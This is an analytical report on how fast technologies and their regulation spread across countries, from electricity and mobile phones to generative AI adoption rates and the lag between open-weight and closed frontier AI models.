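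India avoided an early British rule that had held back the electricity industry. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882, passed when the industry had barely begun, let local authorities buy out a private electricity company after 21 years. Few investors put money in, because they feared losing the business before it had repaid them. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. India's act of 1910, which drew on the British laws, allowed a licence to run for up to 50 years before a local authority could buy the company.

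Independent regulators spread in the same way. The United States gave a federal commission authority over interstate telephone companies in 1910 and created the Federal Communications Commission in 1934. Britain created its own regulator in 1984. India and Brazil set up independent telecommunications regulators in 1997, when they could draw on decades of American practice and more than ten years of British experience.

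Countries did not always copy laws by choice. India was under British rule when it passed the 1885 and 1910 acts, and its government answered to London. The acts show that a law could spread between countries faster than the technology it governed, but they are weaker evidence of what an independent government would have done with the extra time.

Some decisions also had to be made before electricity was widely used. In the mid-1890s, Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. Each city's network grew from its first machines. By the time Japan's parliament passed the 1911 law, both systems had customers with matching equipment, and the country has kept two frequencies ever since. When the 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in the east, the converters between the two halves could carry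 only about one gigawatt, roughly the output of one large reactor. To prevent this split, a rule on frequency would have had to be in force when the first generators arrived, decades before rules on household prices or safety mattered to most Japanese people.

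## Computers, the internet and mobile phones

Personal computers and mobile phones took an average of 14 years to reach a country, and the internet took 6, according to WIPO. The second, third and fourth generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G) took an average of 8, 7 and 2 years. 2G carried digital calls and text messages, 3G made mobile internet practical, and 4G made it fast enough for video.

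Lags in the table are in years from the invention date. The third column gives the number of countries with a usable estimate, out of all those with data.

| Technology | Invention date | Countries | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 of 64 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 of 73 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 of 45 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
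| 2G | 1991 | 23 of 110 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 3G | 2001 | 43 of 87 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 of 54 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

Late countries also followed early ones much more closely. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentile countries was 6 years for computers and 8 years for both mobile phones and the internet, compared with 52 years for electricity.

Comin and Mestieri had already found the same averages for computers, mobile phones and the internet, from almost the same data.

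The network averages are much less reliable than the other three. For 2G, WIPO had to discard four-fifths of its estimates, probably because the data begin in 2000, nine years after the first 2G service opened in Finland. By then many countries had built most of their networks, and the data missed the early bend in the adoption curve that is used to estimate the starting date. The 3G data begin six years after launch and the 4G data three years after.

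The internet's average arrival date is 1989, six years after 1983. In 1989, two years before the World Wide Web opened to the public, most countries with a connection had it only at a few universities, so most people got the internet much later.

### People with a signal and people with a phone

WIPO's figures for intensity of use seem to show that poorer countries overtook rich ones. The table gives each figure as a share of the average for advanced economies.

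| Technology | Mean | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | What the data count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 50% | 19% | 106% | Computers |
| Mobile phones | 43% | 12% | 105% | Users |
| Internet | 44% | 13% | 109% | People with access |
| 2G | 110% | 90% | 134% | People within range of a signal |
| 3G | 98% | 62% | 146% | People within range of a signal |
| 4G | 135% | 76% | 297% | People within range of a signal |

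Most of the contrast comes from the different measures in the last column. The data for computers, mobile phones and the internet come from the CHAT data set, which counts machines, phone users and people with access to the network (Comin and Hobijn, 2009, *The CHAT Dataset*). For 2G, 3G and 4G, WIPO used International Telecommunication Union figures on the number of people a network covers, which include anyone living within range of a mast, with or without a phone.

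Suppose a country has 10 million people, its networks reach 9 million of them, and 3 million own a suitable phone. Coverage is then 90%, but use is 30%. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, estimates that about three billion people worldwide live within range of mobile internet but don't use it.

Coverage also fits the estimating equation badly. Comin and Hobijn built their method for totals that can keep growing, such as kilowatt-hours, but coverage stops growing when a network reaches the whole population. The problem is clearest for 4G, where a tenth of countries have an intensity of 297% or more. No country can cover three times as large a share of its people as a rich country that already covers nearly everyone.

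The two groups of figures also cover different years, since CHAT ends in 2003 and the network data run to 2023. The 43% for mobile phones therefore dates from when few Africans had one, and it would probably be higher today.

One of WIPO's main findings is that the gap in intensity of use widened for older technologies but has narrowed for those invented after 1990. The only technologies in its sample from after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, so the reversal coincides exactly with the change from counting machines and users to counting people within range of a signal.

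Other evidence also suggests that the gap narrowed. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, updated the CHAT data and mostly compared use per person. They found strong convergence between countries in consumer technologies, and slower and less complete convergence in the technologies firms use in production. So poorer countries have probably been catching up in phones, but the network data can't show by how much.

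To plan rules, a government needs coverage figures to see when people could start to use a service, and user numbers to see when large-scale effects begin.

### When the mobile phone was first for sale

The 14-year lag for mobile phones runs from Martin Cooper's test call in 1973, ten years before anyone could buy such a phone. Dajer (2019), in *The Mobile Phone*, dates the first automatic cellular service to Tokyo in 1979. The Nordic countries followed in 1981 and the United States in 1983. Starting the count from these dates shortens every lag by the same number of years:

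| Count starts from | 10th percentile | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test call, 1973 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Service in Tokyo, 1979 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Service in the Nordic countries, 1981 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Service in the United States, 1983 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Early mobile phone services were mainly for cars. Japan's 1979 system was a car telephone, and the country's first portable phone service dates from 1987, according to its National Museum of Nature and Science. American regulators approved the first commercial handheld phone in September 1983, according to Motorola Solutions. But most cellular phones in the United States were car phones until the mid-1990s, according to *Calling on the Road* (2025), a history from the engineering association IEEE.

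Regulation caused part of the American delay. Motorola lobbied the Federal Communications Commission for years before the commission decided in 1981 to grant two licences in each local market. The country's first commercial systems opened in 1983, in Chicago and in Washington and Baltimore, according to IEEE.

Between the 1973 prototype and the American launch in 1983, the government of a follower country could have started to plan, but it couldn't have seen how customers behaved or what went wrong. After the American launch, the average country had four years to learn from others before its own first service opened. The 14-year figure therefore greatly overstates how much a government could have learned in advance.

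### Why they spread faster

Mobile phones made it cheaper to add each customer, because operators don't need to run a wire to every one. One mast serves everyone within several kilometres, so an operator can start selling once a few masts are working and add more as money comes in. Total costs are still high. Comin and Mestieri class mobile phone service as "quite capital intensive", along with the railways and the telegraph, and found no link between how much capital a technology needs and when it was invented.

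Handsets also became much cheaper. The first commercial handheld phone cost $3,995 in 1984. In 2005, Motorola agreed to supply operators in poorer countries with handsets for less than $40. A family could buy one phone and share it, and shopkeepers sold calls by the minute to people without a phone.

Prepaid billing brought in customers whom telephone companies had refused. A company that sends a monthly bill needs an address, some proof of income and a way to collect debts. Prepaid customers pay first, often for a few minutes at a time, so the operator doesn't risk unpaid bills. Operators introduced prepaid service in the mid-1990s, and within about a decade more than nine in ten African mobile subscriptions were prepaid.

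Most governments had kept the landline network as a state monopoly, but they licensed private companies, often two or more in competition, to run mobile networks. In 2001, Nigeria's state company had roughly half a million working landlines for about 120 million people. That January the government auctioned mobile licences at $285 million each, and by the end of 2004 Nigerians had about nine million mobile subscriptions.

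Computers and the internet relied on existing networks. A computer needed only an electrical socket, and early home internet connections ran over telephone lines, so countries with few lines had little for the early internet to run on. Each new mobile generation could reuse masts, sites and customers from the one before, which helps to explain why the average lag fell from 8 years for 2G to 2 years for 4G. WIPO also distinguishes technologies that use existing infrastructure from those that need a new network.

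### Skipping the landline

Sub-Saharan Africa has never had as many as two landlines for every hundred people, and most households' first telephone was a mobile phone. Development economists call this leapfrogging, meaning that a country adopts a newer technology without first building up the older one.

WIPO's high figures for 2G and 4G are weak evidence of leapfrogging because they measure coverage, though WIPO calls them "compelling". Counts of lines and phones are better evidence. WIPO's estimates based on actual connections or users put intensity of use at 28% of the rich-country level for the telephone and 43% for mobile phones. The mobile phone data end in 2003, before most of the growth in Africa.

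Leapfrogging didn't give people everything that a landline network would have. Sub-Saharan Africa still has only about one fixed broadband connection per hundred people, so most internet users there go online by phone, and they often pay for each megabyte. Mobile networks also need electricity, and operators in areas without a grid have had to run their masts on diesel generators.

### What predicted computer adoption

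Countries differed far more in how many computers they bought than in when the first ones arrived. In *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion*, Caselli and Coleman (2001) studied the differences in purchases from 1970 to 1990. Few countries had figures for spending on computers, so Caselli and Coleman used imports of computer equipment per worker. Imports were a good measure of investment for most countries because they made no computers.

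In 1990 the median country imported $5.42 of computer equipment per worker and the highest figure was $1,133, about 200 times as much. The economists then used regression, a method that estimates how much one factor matters when others are held constant, to find which features of a country went with higher imports. They ran it on three samples:

- all countries with enough data;
- only countries that reported no computer exports, which almost certainly had no computer industry;
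- a small group with production data, for which they could add domestic output to imports and subtract exports.

Education and trade mattered in all three samples. When the share of workers with more than primary schooling was one percentage point higher, computer investment per worker was about 1% higher in the full sample and up to 5% higher among the non-exporters. When a country imported 10% more manufactured goods per worker from rich countries, it invested about 6% more in computers in the full sample, 10% more among the non-exporters and 4% more in the production sample. Computers were a tiny part of these imports, so they can't account for the link. Caselli and Coleman think people learned from the firms and products that trade exposed them to, which came from countries where computers were already common.

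Countries with high overall investment also had more computers, and those with large farming sectors had fewer, though each result held in only two of the samples. The share of people who spoke English made no difference once the economists had allowed for the other factors. Sub-Saharan African countries often bought more computers than their schooling, trade and investment would predict.

The results come from comparing countries. When Caselli and Coleman looked only at changes within each country, almost none of the factors had a statistically detectable effect. The study therefore shows what kind of country adopted computers heavily, but it is poor evidence that a country could speed up adoption by, for example, expanding its schools. It also covers years when offices and factories bought most computers.

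### Regulators for telephone companies

An independent telecoms regulator is a public body, separate from any telephone company, that issues licences, settles disputes between operators and can fine them. About a dozen countries had one in 1990, more than 100 by 2002 and about 150 by 2008.

Independent telecoms regulators spread partly through a trade agreement. In 1997, 69 governments in the World Trade Organization agreed to open parts of their telecoms markets, and most of them accepted a common set of principles, including one that requires a regulator independent of the companies it oversees. Lenders such as the World Bank also pressed for regulators when they helped governments privatise state telephone companies.

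The next table dates widespread use from the first year a country had at least one mobile subscription for every two people. Some people have two subscriptions, so half the population did not have a phone until somewhat later.

| Country | First mobile service | Independent regulator | One subscription for every two people | Years from regulator to widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1990 | 1997 | 2006 | 9 |
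| India | 1995 | 1997 | 2010 | 13 |
| Kenya | 1992 | 1999 | 2010 | 11 |

The three governments created their regulators mainly to deal with landline monopolies. They did so after the first mobile service began, but about a decade before mobile phones were widely used.

India auctioned its first mobile licences two years before it had a regulator, and even that short delay caused problems. Companies promised fees that their revenue from calls could never cover, and several fell behind on their payments. In 1999 the government replaced the fixed fees with a share of each company's revenue, and growth picked up afterwards.

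### Mobile money in Kenya

In March 2007 the Kenyan operator Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone. A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, and receives the same amount as a balance on the phone. The customer can send this money by text message to another person, who collects cash from an agent elsewhere.

When Safaricom proposed M-Pesa, its mobile payment service, Kenya had no law for a telephone company that held the public's money. Similar services had existed in the Philippines since 2001, but no country had one that most households used, so Kenya's central bank could learn little from other countries. The central bank relied on its general duty to promote sound payment systems. In February 2007 it sent Safaricom a letter of no objection, which let M-Pesa start on certain conditions. Safaricom had to keep customers' money in a trust account at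 a commercial bank, where Safaricom's creditors could not reach it, and could not lend the money out. Caps on balances and transfers limited what any one customer could lose.

Kenya's banks objected that Safaricom was in effect taking deposits without a banking licence. At the end of 2008 the acting finance minister ordered a review, and early in 2009 the authorities reported that the service was sound.

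By late 2009, about 70% of Kenyan households had at least one user of M-Pesa, a mobile money service. Parliament passed the National Payment System Act two years later, in 2011, and the detailed regulations followed in 2014.

The central bank could manage the gap because one domestic company, Safaricom, ran almost the whole service. Safaricom could have lost its licence, so it had a strong reason to cooperate. Before the first customer signed up, the conditions in the letter also dealt with the most serious danger, that customers would lose their savings. A similar letter would have been much less effective with many small providers or a company with no office in Kenya.

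### Computer crime

Laws against computer crime came early because even a few users could do harm. Florida passed one in 1978, after employees at a dog-racing track used its computer to print fake winning tickets. The United States Congress followed in 1984 and widened its law in 1986. About half of American homes had a computer by 2000, 14 years after the 1986 act.

Robert Morris, whom California's policy report cited as a case of oversight without formal governance, was convicted under the 1986 act. Congress had passed it two years before he released his program, so prosecutors did not have to stretch an older law to cover what he did.

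Britain had no specific law against breaking into computers when two men broke into Prestel, an early online information service, in the mid-1980s. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, arguing that a password typed into a computer was a false instrument. The House of Lords rejected this argument in 1988, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU computer virus spread from Manila to millions of machines around the world in a few days. Investigators identified a former computing student, but prosecutors dropped the case because no Philippine law covered what he had done. Within weeks, the Philippine Congress passed an electronic commerce bill it was already considering, with a clause against hacking and viruses, but the law could not apply to earlier acts. A fuller cybercrime act followed in 2012.

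Countries need to cooperate on cases like this one, but the main treaty for doing so was slow to arrive. In 1989 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, published a list of computer offences that its members should outlaw. It set up a committee to draft a treaty in 1997 and opened the Budapest Convention for signature in November 2001. The convention requires its members to outlaw certain acts, give police the power to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. It took effect in July 2004, three years after half of Americans were online. About 80 countries have now joined, including the Philippines in 2018.

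Russia refused to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, mainly because it objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored abroad without asking the other government. In 2019 it won a vote at the United Nations to start work on a global treaty. The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, about six years after half the world's people were online, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it. Human rights groups and technology companies have criticised the treaty, saying it gives police surveillance powers with too few safeguards.

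### What 6 to 14 years allows

A lag of 6 to 14 years is long enough to make a rule but leaves little time for watching others first. Suppose a rule takes 5 years to build. The window for the average country would then be:

- personal computers, from 1973: 14 − 5 = 9 years
- internet, from 1983: 6 − 5 = 1 year
- mobile phones, from the American launch in 1983: 4 − 5 = −1 year

Countries that got these three technologies late had little extra time to prepare rules. The 90th percentile of countries came only 6 to 8 years after the 10th. A country near the back that needed 5 years to build a rule therefore had 1 to 3 years to study the countries near the front, compared with 47 years for electricity.

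Governments had more time before mobile phones were widely used. Brazil, India and Kenya reached one mobile subscription for every two people 15 to 18 years after their first service, which was long enough to set up a regulator and correct early mistakes. The mobile money service M-Pesa reached most Kenyan households in under three years because they already had phones.

A positive window helps only if the government uses it. The Philippines connected to the internet in 1994, 11 years after the 1983 invention date. With a build time of 5 years, its window was 6 years, so a government that started in 1989 would have had a computer crime law in force on the day of the first connection. The United States had passed its own act in 1986, and the Council of Europe published its list of offences in 1989. The Philippines passed its first computer crime law in 2000, after the ILOVEYOU virus.

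## How far AI use has spread across countries

ChatGPT reached most countries in the same week, but three and a half years later fewer than one in five working-age people worldwide were using any generative AI product. Evidence on first use is limited, and estimates of widespread use vary greatly. Recent estimates for Kenya include both 8.7% and 97.5%.

### First use

WIPO states that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days, but it gives no count of countries and no list of exceptions. It cites *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), in which Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues studied OpenAI's user records up to July 2025, mostly to describe who uses the chatbot and for what. WIPO's statement is not an adoption lag of the kind it calculated for other technologies. It left generative AI out of those estimates because the equation needs long-run data, which do not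 exist yet.

ChatGPT plausibly spread to many countries quickly, because it was a free website that nobody had to import or install. The World Bank economists Yan Liu and He Wang tracked its web traffic and found that the American share fell to about 25% within a month of its launch and later settled near 20%. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had roughly 500 million unique users a month, equal to about 12.5% of the world's workforce. These figures show that use outside the United States soon exceeded use within it, but not how many countries that use came from.

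OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, and Anthropic does not offer its chatbot Claude in any of these places either. ChatGPT became available in Ukraine only in February 2023. Some people in these places still gained access with a foreign phone number and software that hides a user's location, so the claim of use in "virtually every country" may be true if a few users are enough to count a country.

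Most users in China first tried generative AI through a domestic product. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release and two weeks after China's rules for public generative AI services took effect. Keeping foreign services out had given the government time to put its rules in force first.

When American companies excluded some countries from their chatbots, they delayed chatbot use there more than they prevented it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model with a free chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. People in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions.

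### How Microsoft measures widespread use

The broadest estimates of widespread use come from Microsoft, which publishes the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, for 147 economies. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the calculation:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

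It has four steps:

1. Microsoft takes data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share them, and counts visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Ernie Bot. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use a month.
2. Where few owners share data, it mixes the country's figure with the world average. If owners agree half as often as the world average, each figure gets half the weight.
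3. It multiplies the result by an index of computers and tablets per working-age person, which runs from 0.1 to 1.
4. It estimates phone users from the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, adds them, and subtracts people who use both.

Suppose step 3 gives 10% and a country has 1.5 times as much mobile as desktop traffic. The share of phone users is then 15%. The overlap is 10% of 15%, or 1.5%, and the final figure is 10 + 15 − 1.5 = 23.5%.

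The phone step matters most in poor countries, where many people have a phone but no computer. It also has the least evidence behind it, because it assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split the rest of their web use, which Misra and colleagues say is hard to validate. They also think more people use both devices than the formula allows for, which would make the final figure slightly too high. The minimum of 0.1 in step 3 raises the estimate for countries with hardly any computers.

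Microsoft has enough data for separate estimates of AI use in only 111 of the 147 economies, and it gives the other 36 a regional average. So Nigeria, with over 200 million people, has the same figure as Niger and ten other West African countries, 9.3% in the second half of 2025. That figure doesn't show whether Nigeria is ahead of its neighbours.

Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and, in part, China. Misra and colleagues found that China's share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's release, but Microsoft's later table lists 15.4% for the first half of 2025 and 16.3% for the second.

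### The figures since 2025

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of rich industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea, and a Global South of mostly poorer ones. The last column of the table shows the North's share divided by the South's.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
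| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The first three rows come from Microsoft's own reports, the latest of which is *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), which reported on Microsoft's September release.

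World use rose by 1.5 points and then by 1.0, but growth may not have slowed, because the periods have different lengths. If each figure is an average over its period, the first rise took about four and a half months and the second took three, so both were about a third of a point a month. But Microsoft also describes the figures for the second half of 2025 as the position at the end of the year. If so, growth did slow.

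### What other sources show

Household surveys, in which people report their own AI use, give very different results for some countries. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a research project by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, surveys Americans aged 18 to 64. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI tools in 2025. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) quotes this figure and one of 64% for people aged 16 to 24.

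| Country | Household survey, 2025 | Microsoft, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.6% | 28.3% |
| Denmark | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Bulgaria | 22.5% | 27.3% |
| Italy | 19.9% | 27.8% |
| Romania | 17.8% | 16.2% |

Microsoft puts the first four countries within 1.4 points of one another, while the surveys spread them over almost 35 points. The American and European surveys used different questions and age groups, so their results are only roughly comparable. Those differences can't explain the contrast between Denmark and Italy, since Eurostat covered both. Part of the reason may be that Microsoft mixes the world average into its estimates, most heavily in parts of Europe, where few owners share data. Where a country has a good household survey, it is a better guide than Microsoft's estimate.

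Surveys of internet users are much less reliable. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) contrasts a survey in which 97.5% of Kenyan adults online had used an AI tool in the past month with another major report's figure of 8.7%. Much of the difference arises because the survey covers only people who are online. Microsoft's data imply that about 36% of Kenyans are, so 97.5% of them would be 35% of all Kenyans, which is still four times 8.7%. People who answer online surveys probably use the internet more than most, and "any AI tool" covers more than chatbots, while Microsoft's method may miss many people who only have phones. The true figure for Kenya could lie almost anywhere between 9% and 35%.

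AI companies also publish data on their own users. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use per working-age person scores 1. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore's score is 23 times Nigeria's, but in Microsoft's data the share of Singaporeans who use AI is only about 6.5 times the share of Nigerians who do. Anthropic counts conversations, so a programmer who uses Claude all day adds far more to a country's score than somebody who asks one question a month. Countries therefore seem to differ much more in how much they use AI than in the share of people who use it, although one company's customers are a poor sample of a population.

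People also use AI differently where it is less common. More than half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Even after accounting for the mix of tasks, people in low-use countries more often handed Claude a whole task, while people in high-use countries more often worked through the task with it. A government worried about jobs would want to know how people use AI, as well as the number of users.

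OpenAI's records are the best evidence that poorer countries are catching up. From these records, Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, and that the number of users was growing faster in lower-income countries. A country that starts from a low base can grow fast and still be far behind, however.

Liu and Wang found that India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico had far more generative AI traffic than their GDP, electricity consumption or search engine traffic would predict. India can have high total traffic for the size of its economy and still score low in Anthropic's data because its population is very large but few people there use AI. Traffic data are also erratic for small countries. Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest in Liu and Wang's data on ChatGPT traffic per internet user, which Misra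 and colleagues attribute to a few heavy users or to the difficulty of measuring traffic in very small populations.

### South Africa's usage lag

Microsoft's series gives a way to calculate a country's usage lag, the number of years since the United States had the same level of use. South Africa's share was 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. The American share had already averaged 26.3% in the first half of 2025, so South Africa's lag was at least about ten months, counting from the middle of one period to the middle of the other.

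South Africa's AI use lagged America's by roughly 15 months. South African use was 23.1% in about mid-February 2026. Microsoft reported that American use grew by 25% between October 2024 and the second half of 2025, when it was 28.3%, so it was 28.3 ÷ 1.25 = 22.6% in October 2024. If American use then rose in a straight line to 26.3% in April 2025, it passed 23.1% in early November 2024.

The lag could be longer, because Misra and colleagues describe American use as steady at around 25% in early 2025. If use was growing that slowly, the United States would have reached 23.1% earlier. South Africa is not typical of sub-Saharan Africa, since it has the highest share in the region. Cambodia and Rwanda were at about 5% and 6% in late 2025, and Microsoft's series starts too late to show when the United States was at those levels.

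South Africa's usage lag of 15 months is far shorter than the average of 46 years that Comin and colleagues found for electricity in 1950. But a usage lag cannot be longer than the technology has existed, and ChatGPT was only 38 months old in February 2026. South Africa's lag was about two-fifths of ChatGPT's age, while the average country's lag for electricity in 1950 was about two-thirds of the technology's age. South Africa's lag will probably grow if its use levels off below the American level.

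### A leading country in 21st place

The calculation assumes that the United States leads in AI use, but Microsoft's data ranked it 21st in early 2026 and again in the second quarter, when 33.0% of its working-age population used AI, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. RYT9 reported a rate of 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates in the same quarter. Singapore was at 64.3%, and Ireland, France and Norway were all just under 50%. All 20 economies ahead of the United States have a usage lag of zero by definition, even though their adoption rates differ widely.

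The United States is itself more than a year behind the United Arab Emirates, which had already reached 59.4% in the first half of 2025. South Africa's time lag behind the Emirates can't be calculated from this series, because the Emirates were far above South Africa's 23.1% when the series began.

Measurement error may explain part of the low American ranking. Misra and colleagues found that the United States and Denmark both had lower use than their incomes would predict, and suggested public sentiment, education and regulation as possible reasons. Yet the household surveys put use in both countries near 50%, well above Italy and Bulgaria. It would make sense to check whether Danish use is actually low before trying to explain it.

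The Emirates' lead is too big to dismiss in the same way, though its exact size is uncertain. Microsoft credits the country's early start: it appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and used AI in public services for years before ChatGPT. A survey found that 67% of people there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024.

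Most governments writing rules about widespread AI use can learn from countries where use is already higher. South Africa ranked 46th in AI use in early 2026, so its officials could study 45 economies where AI use was more widespread, including several with similar or lower incomes, such as Jordan and Colombia. How much they could learn from each would depend on how long it had been ahead.

### What predicts use

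Income is the strongest predictor of how widely a country uses AI. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and the share of people using AI, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. Use rises more slowly with income among rich countries, most of which fall between 25% and 45%.

Much of the effect of income seems to come through internet access. Among the countries with their own estimates, Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 with the lowest internet access. In those 15, 9% of working-age people used AI, compared with an average of 17% for the wider group. Among people with internet access, however, the share was 23%, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Zambia, 12% of the population used AI, but 34% of people online did. Misra and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is access rather than a lack of demand.

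Microsoft's later figures suggest that access is only about half of the story. In early 2026, 90.1% of people in the Global North used the internet and 65.7% in the South. If the South had the North's access and its internet users went on using AI at the current rate, the share would be:

15.4 ÷ 65.7 × 90.1 ≈ 21.1%

That would cut the gap with the North from 12.1 points to 6.4. Even this is probably optimistic, because people still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online, and Misra and colleagues expect them to take up AI more slowly. People in the South are also less likely to have basic digital skills (48%, compared with about 70% in the North).

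Language matters too, but the evidence is mixed. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries where people mostly speak languages with little training data, even after adjusting for income and internet access. It named Malawi and Laos as examples. Malawi is a poor example, because its figure is a regional average shared with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique.

South Korea and Japan provide better evidence on how language affects AI use. On the Korean university entrance exam, the original model behind the free version of ChatGPT scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. AI use in South Korea rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later, the largest gain anywhere. In Japan it rose from 16.7% to 24.7% over the same period, as models improved in Japanese. The timing alone can't show how much language contributed, because Korea also had other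 changes, such as government programmes and a craze for AI pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli.

If language is a large part of the barrier, each new model could sharply raise AI use in many countries at once, without any change in incomes or networks. Twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 were in Asia, including Laos, where the share of users rose by 31%.

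### Whether the gap is closing

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has widened in percentage points, but the ratio between them has barely changed. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, use rose by 5.9 points in the North and 3.1 points in the South, or by 26% and 24% of their starting levels. Microsoft describes a widening divide, with use growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, but this compares growth in percentage points. When two groups grow at the same rate from different starting levels, the gap in points widens, which is normal in the early part of an S-shaped curve. The gap will start to shrink only when the leaders level off or the followers grow faster in proportion.

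*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) also describes the divide as persistent and widening, but it relies on Microsoft's data for this claim, so it adds no separate evidence. WIPO expects that generative AI may converge as 3G and 4G did, but the comparison is weak because WIPO's figures for those networks measure coverage rather than use.

In January 2026, Anthropic's economists estimated that US states could reach equal use of Claude per person within two to five years, about ten times as fast as earlier technologies spread across the country in the twentieth century. They found little sign that countries were converging in the same way.

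## How long the strongest AI stays in a few countries

When a country needs rules on dangerous AI abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, depends most on when people there can run or build a strong model themselves. They can run one once a developer releases an open-weight model that matches the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). That date is nearly the same for every country.

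In 2026 most of the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek, while the best closed models were American. The gap between open and closed models was therefore nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and American models.

### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when no available model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI study found a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

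Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew each day until a better open model came out.

Five months is longer than Epoch AI's average partly because Epoch AI uses a generous rule for catching up. The scores are uncertain, so it counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points, and the best closed models took eight and a half months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

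The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) plotted the combined scores of the strongest American and Chinese models over time. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with American models when GPT-5 came out. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in showing that American models lead, but the points gap in Epoch AI's data suggests a similar delay.

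The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking skills only. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Going by release dates, the open model was four to seven months behind. AISI's internal tests of earlier open models had shown lags of six to ten months.

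Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking skills. On it, Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of findings.

| Source | Comparison | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, many tests, early 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
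| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |

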